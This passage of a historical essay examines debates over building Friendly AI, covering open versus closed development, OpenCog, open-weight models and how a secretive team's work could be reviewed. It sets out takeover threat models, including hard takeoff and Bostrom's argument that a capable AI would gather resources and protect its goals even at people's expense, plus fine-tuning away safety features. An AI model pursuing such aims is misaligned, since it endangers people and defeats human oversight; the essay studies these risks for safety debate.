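This is a good test, because he lost something by being cautious, whereas people can often apologise without losing anything. But it is still limited evidence. Suppose that 20 out of 100 would-be builders have sound judgement, that all 100 have made a mistake this large, and that 90% of the sound ones eventually admit it but only 30% of the others do. Then 18 sound people and 24 unsound ones will admit it, so an admission raises the chance of sound judgement from 20% to about 43%. These numbers are invented,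 but they illustrate how an admission can count in somebody's favour without being nearly enough reason to trust them with that much power.

Yudkowsky's own history also suggests that one correction may not be enough, since he found two serious errors in his plans and so had some reason to expect a third. In 2004 he wrote that he had made a huge philosophical blunder about morality at sixteen and did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. According to the 2008 essay, he still did not stop in 2001, after he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI, and needed a second realisation in late 2002.

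Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, doubted that waiting was safe. In the comments he argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving it this way would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a less careful group would build one first. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligence, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

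Yudkowsky replied, "You're not being graded on a curve," meaning that a design that kills everyone is a failure even if every rival design is worse. He was right about the design, but Legg was choosing between risks, and refusing to build does not remove the risk from other people's projects. Although Legg's argument has the same weakness as any builder's appeal to worse rivals, Yudkowsky's rule can leave a careful builder with no influence.

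### Keeping a team sane

Even under Yudkowsky's rule, somebody has to decide when it is safe to proceed. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Wei Dai considered the argument that it was too early to reject the Institute's plan. Even if building a Friendly AI currently looked likely to increase the risk, the argument went, further investigation might change that estimate, so a team should investigate seriously before deciding whether to continue.

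The people best placed to make the decision would be the ones who had spent years on the project. By then they might be overconfident, reluctant to abandon their work, or attached to seeing themselves as the people who would build a Friendly AI. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai asked what could ever justify such a team in believing that it had succeeded where attempts to solve philosophical problems usually fail.

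*Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (Dai, 2012) listed what critics wanted the Institute to do instead, including working on computer security, improving laws and studying ways to upload minds. Hardly any of the critics agreed with each other. Dai had noticed that he tended to be most optimistic about the technologies he knew least about. He concluded that he could not trust any of the critics, including himself, and he did not think Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better.

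One commenter pointed out that critics can disagree about the best plan and still be right that a particular plan is bad. Suppose there are 10,000 possible research topics, and each of three critics lists ten that include the best one. Together they will name at most 28 topics, so a bad plan will almost certainly be on none of their lists, even if each critic has a different favourite. Dai agreed that the disagreement did not vindicate the Institute, but he worried that people's answers contained so much error that nobody could learn much from them.

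Even if nobody's judgement is good enough, a team might be able to organise itself so that one person's lapse does less damage. A commenter on Dai's question suggested that a researcher who is perfectly rational 99% of the time but has occasional fits of rage could be more dangerous than a steadier colleague who is slightly less rational on average. With the right rules, a team might be able to work safely with the first researcher.

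Rules like these can help when one member loses their temper or makes a careless decision. They help much less when every member makes the same mistake, which is probably more common in a team selected for commitment. Yudkowsky's original plan relied on believers who would not have second thoughts, but a member who had them might have been the only one to notice such a mistake.

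## Would open-source development have been safer?

Supporters of open development wanted to publish the design so that outside skeptics with no stake in it could look for mistakes. The most active of them, Hibbard and Goertzel, also had their own ideas about how to build a safe AGI. Hibbard's *Open Source AI* and a paper on OpenCog by Goertzel and David Hart were both workshop papers at the AGI-08 conference in Memphis.

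### What Hibbard expected from openness

Hibbard started from the problem that agents may serve themselves instead of the people they represent, as legislators may do with voters and managers with shareholders. The usual protection is to let people see what their agents are doing. Hibbard thought that whoever designed or paid for a superintelligence would be an agent of all humanity, "whether they like it or not". He wanted law and public opinion to recognise this and to require an open design.

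Published code doesn't show what an AI's owners are using it for, so Hibbard later asked for openness about that too. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) gave the example of Volkswagen, where trade secrecy had protected the company's lie about what its emissions software did.

Hibbard supported his call for outside reviewers by citing a 2006 argument between Legg and Yudkowsky about whether anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly. Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard thought this made no difference, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. He saw outside inspection as the next best thing if nobody could guarantee friendliness.

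Hibbard too quickly dismissed the distinction between proving that a program will never change a particular line of its own code and proving what the program will accomplish. A mathematician can do the first without the second, provided the hardware works. But someone still has to check that the hardware works and that the line means "be friendly", and outsiders could help with both.

Finally, Hibbard expected openness to make the politics less hostile. If the public could see that experts they trusted had examined the design, they would feel included in the decision, and governments could regulate AI on the advice of bodies such as the US National Academies. His evidence came from releasing the code for his own 3D data visualisation software. He had been nervous about doing so, but nothing he feared had happened, and the mailing lists never had a flame war. A proprietary system in his department,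 by contrast, had produced mistrust and technical problems. He called this evidence anecdotal. It suggests that open projects can attract pleasant and helpful people, but it is weak evidence about misuse, because it is hard to hurt anyone with visualisation software.

Hibbard had a better answer to people who compared AI to nuclear weapons. He agreed that humanity had arguably benefited from keeping the details of those weapons secret. But he argued that the people who control a bomb have little reason to use it, because they would destroy wealth and lose legitimacy, while the owners of a superintelligence could become richer and more powerful by using it selfishly. This is a good reason to distrust a small group with a secret AI, but anyone who downloads the code of an open-source AI would face the same temptation.

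Hibbard and Muehlhauser came close to identifying why they disagreed when they compared their fears in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that learned the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominated everyone else for them. He thought any machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

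Openness looks much better if Hibbard was right that the main danger is an AI that faithfully serves a few people, because giving everybody the design weakens those few. But it adds risk if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, since every extra builder could cause an accident.

### What OpenCog was for

OpenCog was a framework for combining different kinds of AI program in one system. Its central component, the AtomSpace, stored knowledge as a large network of linked concepts. Separate modules for reasoning, learning and perception could read from the AtomSpace and add to it, and a scheduler divided the computer's time among them. Researchers could plug in their own modules without building a complete AI system.

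By early 2012, its developers were applying it to video-game characters, robots and conversation, and Goertzel estimated that they had implemented about half the design. He expected the finished system to resemble a gifted but ignorant child that people would have to educate. In the game project, for example, human players would teach the AI, which would learn from how they treated it and one another.

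The developers planned to use version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version of a program to supply the source code. This requirement does not apply to people who change the program and only run it privately, so the licence could not make a secretive group disclose its changes.

OpenCog does not show that the Singularity Institute had returned to the open-source plan it dropped in 2000. Goertzel had the title of director of research, but he says he directed no research there apart from OpenCog. The relationship weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the Institute's leader, and the Institute then decided that OpenCog was outside its focus.

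### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010, Goertzel wrote a blog post about AGI, and many readers influenced by the Singularity Institute commented that they hoped OpenCog would fail before it killed everybody. He responded with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which is also on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

The Scary Idea was his name for the claim that building advanced AGI without a proven theory of Friendliness is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". Goertzel agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity. He objected to "highly likely", and complained that nobody had set out a clear argument for it, so he reconstructed one himself:

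| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people. | Reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may quickly lose its respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed over time and take many forms, so they are probably fairly robust. |
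| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it. | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and progress to that point will be fairly gradual. |
| A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without provable Friendliness will very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist. | Unknown. The odds depend on features of the AGI that researchers can learn about only by experiment. |

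Goertzel accepted that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but his doubts about the last two premises are weaker than they look. Gradual progress up to human level gives people more warning but does not rule out a sudden jump afterwards. And if nobody knows how a hard takeoff would turn out, that is a reason to be careful about starting one. Goertzel answered that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He was right that the Institute's supporters needed to show it was likely, because they were telling him that success would kill everyone.

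LessWrong readers discussed the essay in *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One suggested that even an AI that was better than people at everything might gain by trading with them, just as a rich country can gain by trading with a less productive one. Others pointed out that this assumes the AI could not turn people's atoms into better workers. If it could, it would have no reason to keep the people.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and "friendliness" is hard to define mathematically. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

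He proposed learning by experiment instead. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, robot maids and other early AGIs, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build something superhuman, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to prevent dangerous technologies.

This plan doesn't fit well with open source, because by the time humanity decided to pause, anybody could have a copy of the most advanced code and keep developing it. Goertzel also wrote that he was much more worried about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about hard takeoffs, and published code helps those people most.

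### Two sets of intuitions

Muehlhauser and Goertzel returned to the essay in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (March 2012). Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: give up the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up his conclusions once he had worked through the arguments.

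Goertzel was especially tired of the argument about random minds. By his account, Anna Salamon had used it in a 2010 talk to his class at Rutgers University. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it with care and make it part of society. This answers the argument as he described it, though a designer who makes a small mistake in the goals could still build a dangerous mind.

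Muehlhauser made a stronger argument in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). He relied on Bostrom's point that some intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and protecting one's goals from change, are useful for almost any purpose. A very capable machine built to solve a mathematical problem would therefore pursue them too, even if that harmed people. Goertzel objected that Bostrom had claimed this only for a "wide range" of goals, which might not include those of the AGIs people actually build. He also thought a superintelligence would be very unlikely to keep a goal as stupid as calculating the digits of pi, though one reader pointed out that some people happily devote their lives to it.

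In his closing message, Goertzel admitted that both sides believed more than they could prove. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could argue only that it might. He also observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is probably true in democratic countries, and it gives builders a large advantage, because the project goes ahead if neither side can prove its case.

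### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, described what a careful open project might do. Since they thought that nobody could guarantee Friendliness, they looked for ways to make it more likely:

- Give the AGI the ability to learn ethics in several ways, including rules, habits, empathy and past cases.
- Teach it ethics through rich interaction with people, suited to its stage of development.
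- Give it a stable hierarchy of goals, with a few at the top that guide much of its behaviour.
- Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
- Connect it to the "Global Brain", their term for the network of people, computers and information online.
- Help people with very different views reach agreement about what they value, and use the results to guide the AGI's goals.
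- Create a community of AGIs with similar ethics that can correct any member that goes wrong.
- Develop AGI and the theory of AGI ethics together.
- Start soon, while computers are still slow enough for the theory to keep up.

They thought the open approach was probably safer. They distrusted self-appointed elites, even saintly ones, and thought a closed group could fail in many ways. For example, outsiders might seize its work, or a member might defect for money or power. They also cited "Linus's law", Raymond's maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They accepted that a terrorist group might copy the code and develop its own version, but noted that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already available to them, apparently because people who join such groups seldom have the skill to turn it into working technology. This is less reassuring if an AGI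 can supply that skill.

Most of the nine suggestions would suit a closed team as well as an open one. But an open project can't make anyone else follow them, because a group in a hurry can take the code and leave out the slow self-improvement or the ethics lessons. Goertzel and Pitt anticipated something like this. They imagined one team building an AGI Nanny while another rushed towards the singularity, each using its own fork of the same code.

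Some of the suggestions also depend on how quickly AGI develops. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a community of AGIs offers no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff, although the others might be able to resist if they had time. Starting early might keep progress slow at first, but the code would still be available when computers became faster.

### Forks and patches

The strongest objection to open-source AGI is that anyone who can inspect the code can also run it. In 2010, developers of the office software OpenOffice feared that its new owner, Oracle, would treat users badly, so they forked the code, using it to make their own version, LibreOffice. Users who didn't trust Oracle could then switch. But forking an AGI to make a better version would not stop somebody else from running a dangerous one.

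A defender of openness argued in an online exchange that a good AI would at least help its owners anticipate attacks and build defences, and that people without one would be worse off. This argument is reasonable if the AIs are roughly equal and the attack is slow enough to resist, but it is much weaker if the first attack succeeds completely.

Open-source security software is the most promising comparison for Hibbard and Goertzel's side. Experts often trust published encryption code more than secret code because many people have tried to break it. When someone finds a flaw, the developers publish a patch and users install it. But Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library, was in the public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. The internet survived because no single theft of data was fatal, and because most administrators could install the patch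 once they knew about it.

Patching may not work for an AGI. If a flawed system can take over within days, there is no time to write a patch, and if the first failure kills everyone, nobody is left to install it. Even if a patch exists, the operator may not want it. A bank installs a patch because the flaw threatens the bank, but someone who runs a reckless AGI for profit or conquest may prefer the version without the safety features, and nobody else can update that copy.

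Whether the benefit of better inspection outweighs the risk from more users depends partly on how many groups run the system. Suppose, as an invented example, that a closed team has a 40% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and that worldwide inspection cuts the chance to 10%. If only one group runs the open version, the risk is a quarter of the closed team's. But suppose that several groups make their own changes, and each has an independent 10% chance of running a fatally flawed AGI. By the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of them does so is 27% with three groups, 41% with five and 88% with twenty.

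Hibbard's 2016 defence of open-source development is strongest if few institutions can run a human-level AI. He expected the first one to need so much computing power that this would be the case, and he thought a fast takeoff was unlikely. He also thought governments could detect secret projects by their use of resources and stop them, provided the public demanded it. Much of the safety in this argument comes from expensive hardware and law enforcement, and published code would be much more dangerous without them.

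Goertzel was more tentative. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), he wrote that he had no "simple, knockout argument" for openness, but that the apparent knockout argument against it was an illusion. He thought it mattered how people would build AGI. If AGI required only one trick, a trustworthy group might reasonably keep that trick secret. If AGI emerged from many components after years of gradual work, the secrets would leak anyway as employees changed jobs, and a large community could improve parts that no company cared about. This resembles Hanson's view that a leader's advantage depends on whether success comes from a few big insights or many small ones. On this argument, people have less to gain by hiding a complicated system, but publishing it could still be unsafe.

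### What became of OpenCog

OpenCog never got close enough to AGI to test any of this. A notice on its main code repository describes the contents as obsolete as of 2021 and "very far" from AGI. Developers had moved the most active parts elsewhere, and some of the remaining code no longer compiled. Anyone could have read and repaired it, but Linus's law works only if enough people want to do so.

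The project continued as OpenCog Hyperon, which Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) described as a new framework based on similar principles, with mostly new code. In November 2025, Robotics and Automation News reported that Goertzel's SingularityNET Foundation and its partners had launched a first alpha version at a conference in Lisbon. It combines neural networks with logic and evolutionary learning, and its makers still promise that "no single company holds the keys". They offer the alpha version as a place to experiment, and it is not yet evidence that open development produces a safer AGI.

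### The open-weight models of 2026

The nearest thing to open-source AGI in 2026 is the open-weight model. A company trains a model and publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, change it and share it. As the critics of openness warned, they can also remove its safety features with further training, and the company can't recall the copies.

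Hibbard wanted a design that experts could read and check for flaws, but the weights of open-weight models are extremely hard to interpret, and companies often keep the training data private. He also wanted public control over AI to accompany publication, which publication alone does not bring. Goertzel wanted a large community to build the AGI together, whereas the developers of most leading open-weight models do the main work in-house and release the result.

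Open-weight models were also weaker than the best closed ones at some of the work that matters most here. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tested whether AI models could build agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, and compared these with agents designed by people. On tests of mathematics, science and programming, no open-weight model built agents that matched the human designs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-v4-Pro was the only open-weight model to reach the required standard anywhere in the study.

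A gap like this may make open-weight models safer to release, because people with access to stronger closed models can look for dangers and prepare defences first. Defenders would then have some of the time they need for the comparison with security software to hold. But that time would come from the closed laboratories' lead, which is not the kind of protection that Hibbard or Goertzel had in mind.

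## Who would have checked a closed team's work?

Outsiders cannot read a closed team's code, so the team has to find its own mistakes or pick someone to look for them. In 2011, soon after the Singularity Institute published its strategic plan, Wei Dai and Carl Shulman argued on LessWrong about whether a well-chosen team could do this. Karnofsky quoted part of the exchange in 2012, and Dai returned to it in 2013.

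### Halt, melt, and catch fire

Dai asked how talented a team would have to be before its attempt to build a Friendly AI did more good than harm. The team might create a dangerous AI by accident while experimenting, or build one with a mistake in its philosophy, theory or code. It might also leak its results or start an arms race. He was seriously concerned that the Institute would go ahead without weighing these dangers properly if it ever had enough money and some fairly competent researchers.

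Shulman cared more about the members' judgement, their motives and the team's culture than about scientific talent, since talented people are more likely to achieve bad outcomes as well as good ones. He would examine motives with background checks. He also wanted the team to find out whether a theory of Friendly AI was feasible before anyone wrote code. If a credible team began to form, he planned to influence who joined it and to choose people who were ready to reconsider.

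Dai then asked him to assume that the Institute had got all of this right. Shulman replied that such a team would set very high standards of proof and recognise its own limits. It could abandon a design it could not show to be safe, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". Shulman expected many potential disasters to turn into projects that produced nothing. He described this readiness to stop as a goal when choosing the team, and did not claim that the Institute could guarantee it.

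Readiness to stop is valuable when a team knows that something is missing. If a team still couldn't prove after eight years of work that its AI would keep the same goals when it rewrote itself, a company with impatient investors might launch the AI anyway, while Shulman's team might scrap it. But Dai feared a different situation, in which the team has a flawed proof.

### Proofs that fail

Dai's evidence came from cryptography, where researchers publish mathematical proofs that a scheme is secure and other people sometimes break the scheme anyway. This happens because either the proof contains an error or its definition of "secure" leaves something out. For example, a proof might show that nobody can read a message by studying the encrypted text, but a real attacker might also measure how long the computer takes to decrypt it.

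He recommended a review of the history of such proofs. Another reader noticed that the review cited an attack by "W. Dai" on SSH2, a protocol for secure remote login. Dai wrote that these mistakes were still happening after decades of research into how to do the proofs and what they should prove. He thought it would be much harder to prove an AI design friendly, and that there would not be decades to improve the methods.

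One reader objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms seem to fail less often. Dai suggested that this was because people can test algorithms, which gets rid of many bad ones before anyone tries to prove them correct, and because it is easier to define a correct algorithm than a secure cryptographic scheme. He thought Friendliness was harder than security both to test and to define. Nobody can test a superintelligence the way a programmer can test a sorting program, by running it a million times and checking the results.

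Strangers also try to break published schemes, as they do with open-source encryption code. If proofs still fail under this kind of attack, there is little reason to expect a proof read only by its designers and their friends to be more reliable. Proof-checking software could catch errors in the team's reasoning, but not a wrong definition of "safe".

Another participant was much more confident, and thought a team of similar people would be very unlikely to build a dangerous AI. The participant's reason was "I know when I understand something and when I yet don't". Some people are better at this than others, but a mathematician with a subtly wrong proof usually feels the same as one with a correct proof, so a team would need to test this ability in some way other than asking its members.

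### The record of philosophy

In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai extended the argument from mathematics to philosophy. Taking the "outside view" of a project means predicting its outcome from the record of similar projects, while taking the "inside view" means predicting it from the details of the project itself. A student with a careful plan may expect to finish a thesis by June, but if nearly everyone in the department finishes late, the outside view is that this student will too.

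Yudkowsky had endorsed the outside view for problems that resemble one another, where people tend to be too optimistic and run into unforeseen trouble. Dai thought philosophical problems fit this description. Philosophers have made progress, but they have settled almost none of their major problems to one another's satisfaction, and a Friendly AI might make its designers' answers permanent.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that only 5 in 100 proposed answers to hard philosophical problems are right, and that a careful team accepts all the right ones and 1 in 10 of the wrong ones. It will accept 5 right answers and 9 or 10 wrong ones, so an answer it accepts has about a 34% chance of being right. If the design depends on three such answers, the chance that all three are right is about 4%. If the team accepted only 1 in 100 of the wrong ones, those chances would rise to about 84% and 59%.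 Philosophy's poor record therefore doesn't make success impossible, but the team's checking has to be extremely reliable.

The first objection was that philosophy looks worse than it is, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once somebody solves it. Dai answered with a passage from the philosopher David Chalmers about a 2009 survey, in which about a thousand professional philosophers typically split between 50–50 and 70–30 on thirty major questions. Dai also thought the problems that had left philosophy were mostly the easier ones, where people could check an answer with a proof or an experiment. The problems in designing a Friendly AI did not seem to be of this kind.

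Yudkowsky replied that philosophical problems are not hard in the way that predicting a protein's structure is. He expected the true answers to fit on a page or less "once all confusion is dispelled". Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be very hard to find, such as the one-word answer to whether P equals NP, a famous question about the limits of efficient computation. He added that nobody knows how to justify a philosophical answer as a proof justifies a mathematical one. People can only look for flaws in it and slowly become more confident as they repeatedly fail to find any. A secret project in a hurry would be short of the time and critics that this process needs.

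Yudkowsky also denied that he could learn much about his own chances from other philosophers' failures. Those who could not agree about free will seemed to him like "entirely different sorts of creatures". He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who he thought had solved free will the same way he had. Yudkowsky would have been nervous if Drescher had then spent decades failing at one of the problems he himself still had to solve.

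Dai asked who else belonged in this group. He mentioned the inventors of utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory, who had missed problems that others later found in their ideas. He also mentioned himself, since he had independently arrived at some of the same decision theory as Yudkowsky. He had written several posts about why he was dissatisfied with Yudkowsky's solution to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Even Drescher was not convinced of an idea about decisions that was important to Yudkowsky's approach when Dai last discussed it with him.

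It can be reasonable to ignore the failures of people who use bad methods. But if only the record of people who think as Yudkowsky does is relevant, there is hardly any record to learn from. There are also hardly any reviewers, because he would have the same reason to discount outsiders' objections.

Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's workshops, disagreed with both of them. He doubted that a good outcome required solving hard philosophical problems first. He thought people could try to build machines that pursued what their owners would want after thinking longer, or that left the owners in control and able to make further choices. He asked Dai for the best example of a problem that had to be solved before human-level AI arrived.

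Dai said he could not name one problem for every design, because each would have hard problems of its own. In Christiano's, somebody would have to explain what "remain in control" meant when an AI would inevitably influence what people chose. Christiano thought such questions were mostly factual, though hard to test. Dai replied that the same was true of finding the security holes in a program, and that the results there had not made him optimistic.

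If Christiano was correct, a team would have to get fewer permanent answers right, and philosophy's poor record would matter less. Neither of them had shown that his view held for every workable design, but Christiano had the easier case because he needed only one design that avoided the problem.

In the thread, Muehlhauser mainly explained why MIRI so often left Dai's criticisms unanswered. He said replying took an enormous amount of time, and gave the example of Bostrom's book, which would take about two and a half years to write and would explain perhaps 10% of the basics of AI risk. Dai called this a generic excuse. He said his posts accepted most of MIRI's assumptions and disputed only one or two points, and he did not see whose criticisms would be worth answering if his were not. Muehlhauser then replied to two of Dai's older posts and offered to continue any discussion that MIRI had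 dropped too soon.

He agreed more with Dai about how much checking the project would need. In a related discussion, he said he had always assumed that building a Friendly AI would take enormous resources, partly to scrutinise philosophical arguments far more thoroughly than philosophy departments do. MIRI had far fewer resources than that in 2013.

### More reviewers or different ones?

Suppose, for illustration, that a team's design has a flaw and each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The chance that every reviewer misses it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, with five reviewers and almost zero with fifty.

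Now suppose that everyone with a certain training is blind to 10% of flaws, perhaps because they all learned the same mistaken assumption. They still find each of the other flaws 20% of the time. The chance that *n* of these reviewers miss a flaw is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ, which never falls below 10%:

| Number of reviewers | Chance that all miss the flaw, if they work independently | Chance that all miss it, if they share a 10% blind spot |
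|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 20% |
| 20 | 1% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 10% |

After the first twenty, further reviewers of the same kind add almost nothing. The team would do much better replacing half of the fifty with people with different training, even if they were no cleverer. If the second group had its own 10% blind spot, independent of the first group's, the chance that all fifty missed the flaw would fall from 10% to about 1%.

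The way the Institute might have formed a Friendly AI team would probably have given its members shared blind spots. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a LessWrong post, proposed finding people with exceptional mathematical ability and training them in AI risk and rationality. The Institute would then concentrate on the few who became deeply committed to both, choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of them, and keep the best after a three-month trial.

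These qualities are sensible for people who may handle a dangerous secret, but the procedure excludes anyone who hears the Institute's arguments and is not persuaded. The readiness to reconsider that Shulman wanted would help only if somebody thought of a good objection.

In the discussion of *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Dai observed that every reasonable suggestion so far would at least double the resources the team needed and slow it down compared with rivals who didn't care about safety. The Institute had little money and expected a race, so it had strong reasons to spend less on checking.

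### What could outsiders see?

In the 2011 exchange, Dai asked the Institute to begin by publishing the reasons for its major decisions. He suggested releasing its board meeting minutes so that outsiders could point out errors and donors could see that the reasoning was sound.

Shulman preferred other kinds of reporting to published minutes, because people would be less frank about possible partners and employees in minuted meetings. Another commenter predicted that the staff would settle everything serious in private beforehand and that the minutes would be "a work of fiction". Muehlhauser also opposed publishing them, because the arguments behind the Institute's decisions were scattered across dozens of conversations, mostly outside board meetings, and the decisions would look arbitrary without them.

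He said he expected to learn more from an hour with Christiano and an hour with Bostrom than from four hours of writing up his thinking for strangers to comment on. He may well have been right, since both were well informed and Christiano at least was quite willing to disagree with Yudkowsky. But the Institute had chosen them and could ignore their advice, so consulting them was not external review.

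Anna Salamon had told people that a public discussion of strategy would take too long or would not give anyone a sense of progress. She later called these excuses and said her real reason had been closer to "I'd like to avoid alienating people" and starting conflicts she could not predict. One critic answered that this made matters worse, because it left everyone to imagine what the alienating strategies were. The critic thought that people who refused to trust an unproven AI should not trust an unproven group of humans either, and that the Institute should make all its work transparent. Someone else replied that almost any strategy for the singularity would upset someone.

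Two years later, many of the arguments were still unwritten. Muehlhauser told Dai that MIRI's strategy meetings quickly reached points that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more but nobody had written down. Dai asked whether he was the only one who thought this was crazy. "You're preaching to the choir," Muehlhauser answered, and said he had tried many ways to get people to write faster.

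Some of the silence was deliberate. Dai had argued that an almost-friendly AI could be worse than one with no interest in people, because a small error in good goals might produce very bad ones. Muehlhauser agreed and said the question deserved more analysis, but that it might be unwise to discuss it in much detail in public. The question bears on whether a team that is probably wrong should try at all, and outsiders could hardly check the Institute's answer without seeing its reasoning.

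### How could a donor judge the team?

Karnofsky approached the problem as someone deciding where to give money. In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute on GiveWell's behalf. He did not feel qualified to judge the Institute's ideas about AI, so he looked for signs that qualified people took them seriously. He found that famous researchers mostly ignored the arguments, and that the people he knew who were best placed to judge them mostly disagreed.

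The Institute's representatives named two impressive supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said that Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal and had found none. This suggests that Tallinn took the question seriously, but a few days of conversation could not settle whether a good rebuttal existed, particularly if the people best able to give one had never studied the arguments.

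Karnofsky then asked for achievements. He argued that a team with rare insight into intelligence should be able to produce something useful and harmless, such as better speech recognition or translation software. He thought this would hold the team accountable to "something other than your own intuitions". The representatives replied that they were trying to publish in academic journals, but that releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous and work against their mission. Karnofsky doubted that the risk outweighed the benefits.

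Karnofsky's test was imperfect because it would have shown only competence at building AI. A company can sell excellent translation software without knowing anything about how to make a superintelligence safe, and the Institute needed both skills.

That May, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the Institute by telephone with Dario Amodei. Karnofsky said he was struggling to find a way to evaluate the team. Tallinn, who had programmed for most of his life, vouched for its members as very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He compared the search for safe AI to looking for a cure for a terminal disease, and thought asking for commercial products was like requiring the cure to have some other use.

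Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei wondered whether this whole way of thinking was "completely off". He suggested that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Tallinn could judge whether the members were clever, but Amodei was asking whether they understood the problem correctly. Members who shared a mistaken idea of it would be poorly placed to correct each other.

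### Karnofsky's objections and Muehlhauser's reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute had built a superintelligence and written what it believed was an airtight argument that the AI was friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience had checked it. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%.

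Karnofsky quoted Dai's comment about cryptography and thought it understated the danger. The team might define its values exactly as it meant to and find that those values were catastrophic. Or the AI might have a flawed model of the world that caused no trouble until the AI had already changed a great deal. He reasoned that, in general, "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". By feedback loops he meant trying something, seeing what happens, adjusting it and trying again.

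He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%, but the estimate shows that he had little faith in review alone. If 100 able people would usually approve a fatal design, most of the danger must come from flaws that none of them would find by reading the design, so another hundred reviewers would not help much. He wanted experiments, and thought that AI used as a tool, without goals of its own, could make those experiments safer.

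The rest of the critique was about the Institute as an organisation. Muehlhauser had already accepted some of it before publication, and he replied at length in July:

- **Endorsements.** Karnofsky thought that an organisation making such enormous claims, if it argued them well, should have won over more impressive people. He doubted that even Thiel agreed with its specific views. Muehlhauser said that the complaint was generally true and that, as far as he knew, the Institute had not tried very hard. He pointed out that the leading AI textbook now discussed its work.
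- **Feedback.** Karnofsky saw no clear measures by which the Institute had agreed to be judged. Muehlhauser agreed that it should test itself where it could, but said that commercial projects would be a large distraction and that a forecast about the next thirty years cannot give quick feedback.
- **Belief in its own rationality.** Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but thought they no more proved that their author was rational than good essays on basketball would prove that somebody could play. He feared that the Institute dismissed critics as less rational and hired people who shared its assumptions. Muehlhauser thought the staff were more rational than most people, but had often overestimated how rational they were, "myself included".
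- **Theft.** In 2009 the Institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser said that two former employees had taken the money and that the Institute had won judgments against both.

After the theft, the Institute had at least three staff members regularly check its accounts, along with a treasurer from outside both the staff and the board. This was a sensible response to having trusted the wrong people. It had no comparable arrangement for its research, where a mistake might do far more harm than missing money and be much harder to notice.

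Muehlhauser also agreed that Friendly AI might be too hard for even the best, most careful researchers, but he argued that not trying was worse, because an AI built without the effort would almost certainly be unfriendly. That is a reason to do the research, but not to trust the team's own judgment that it has finished.

### Why were the experts silent?

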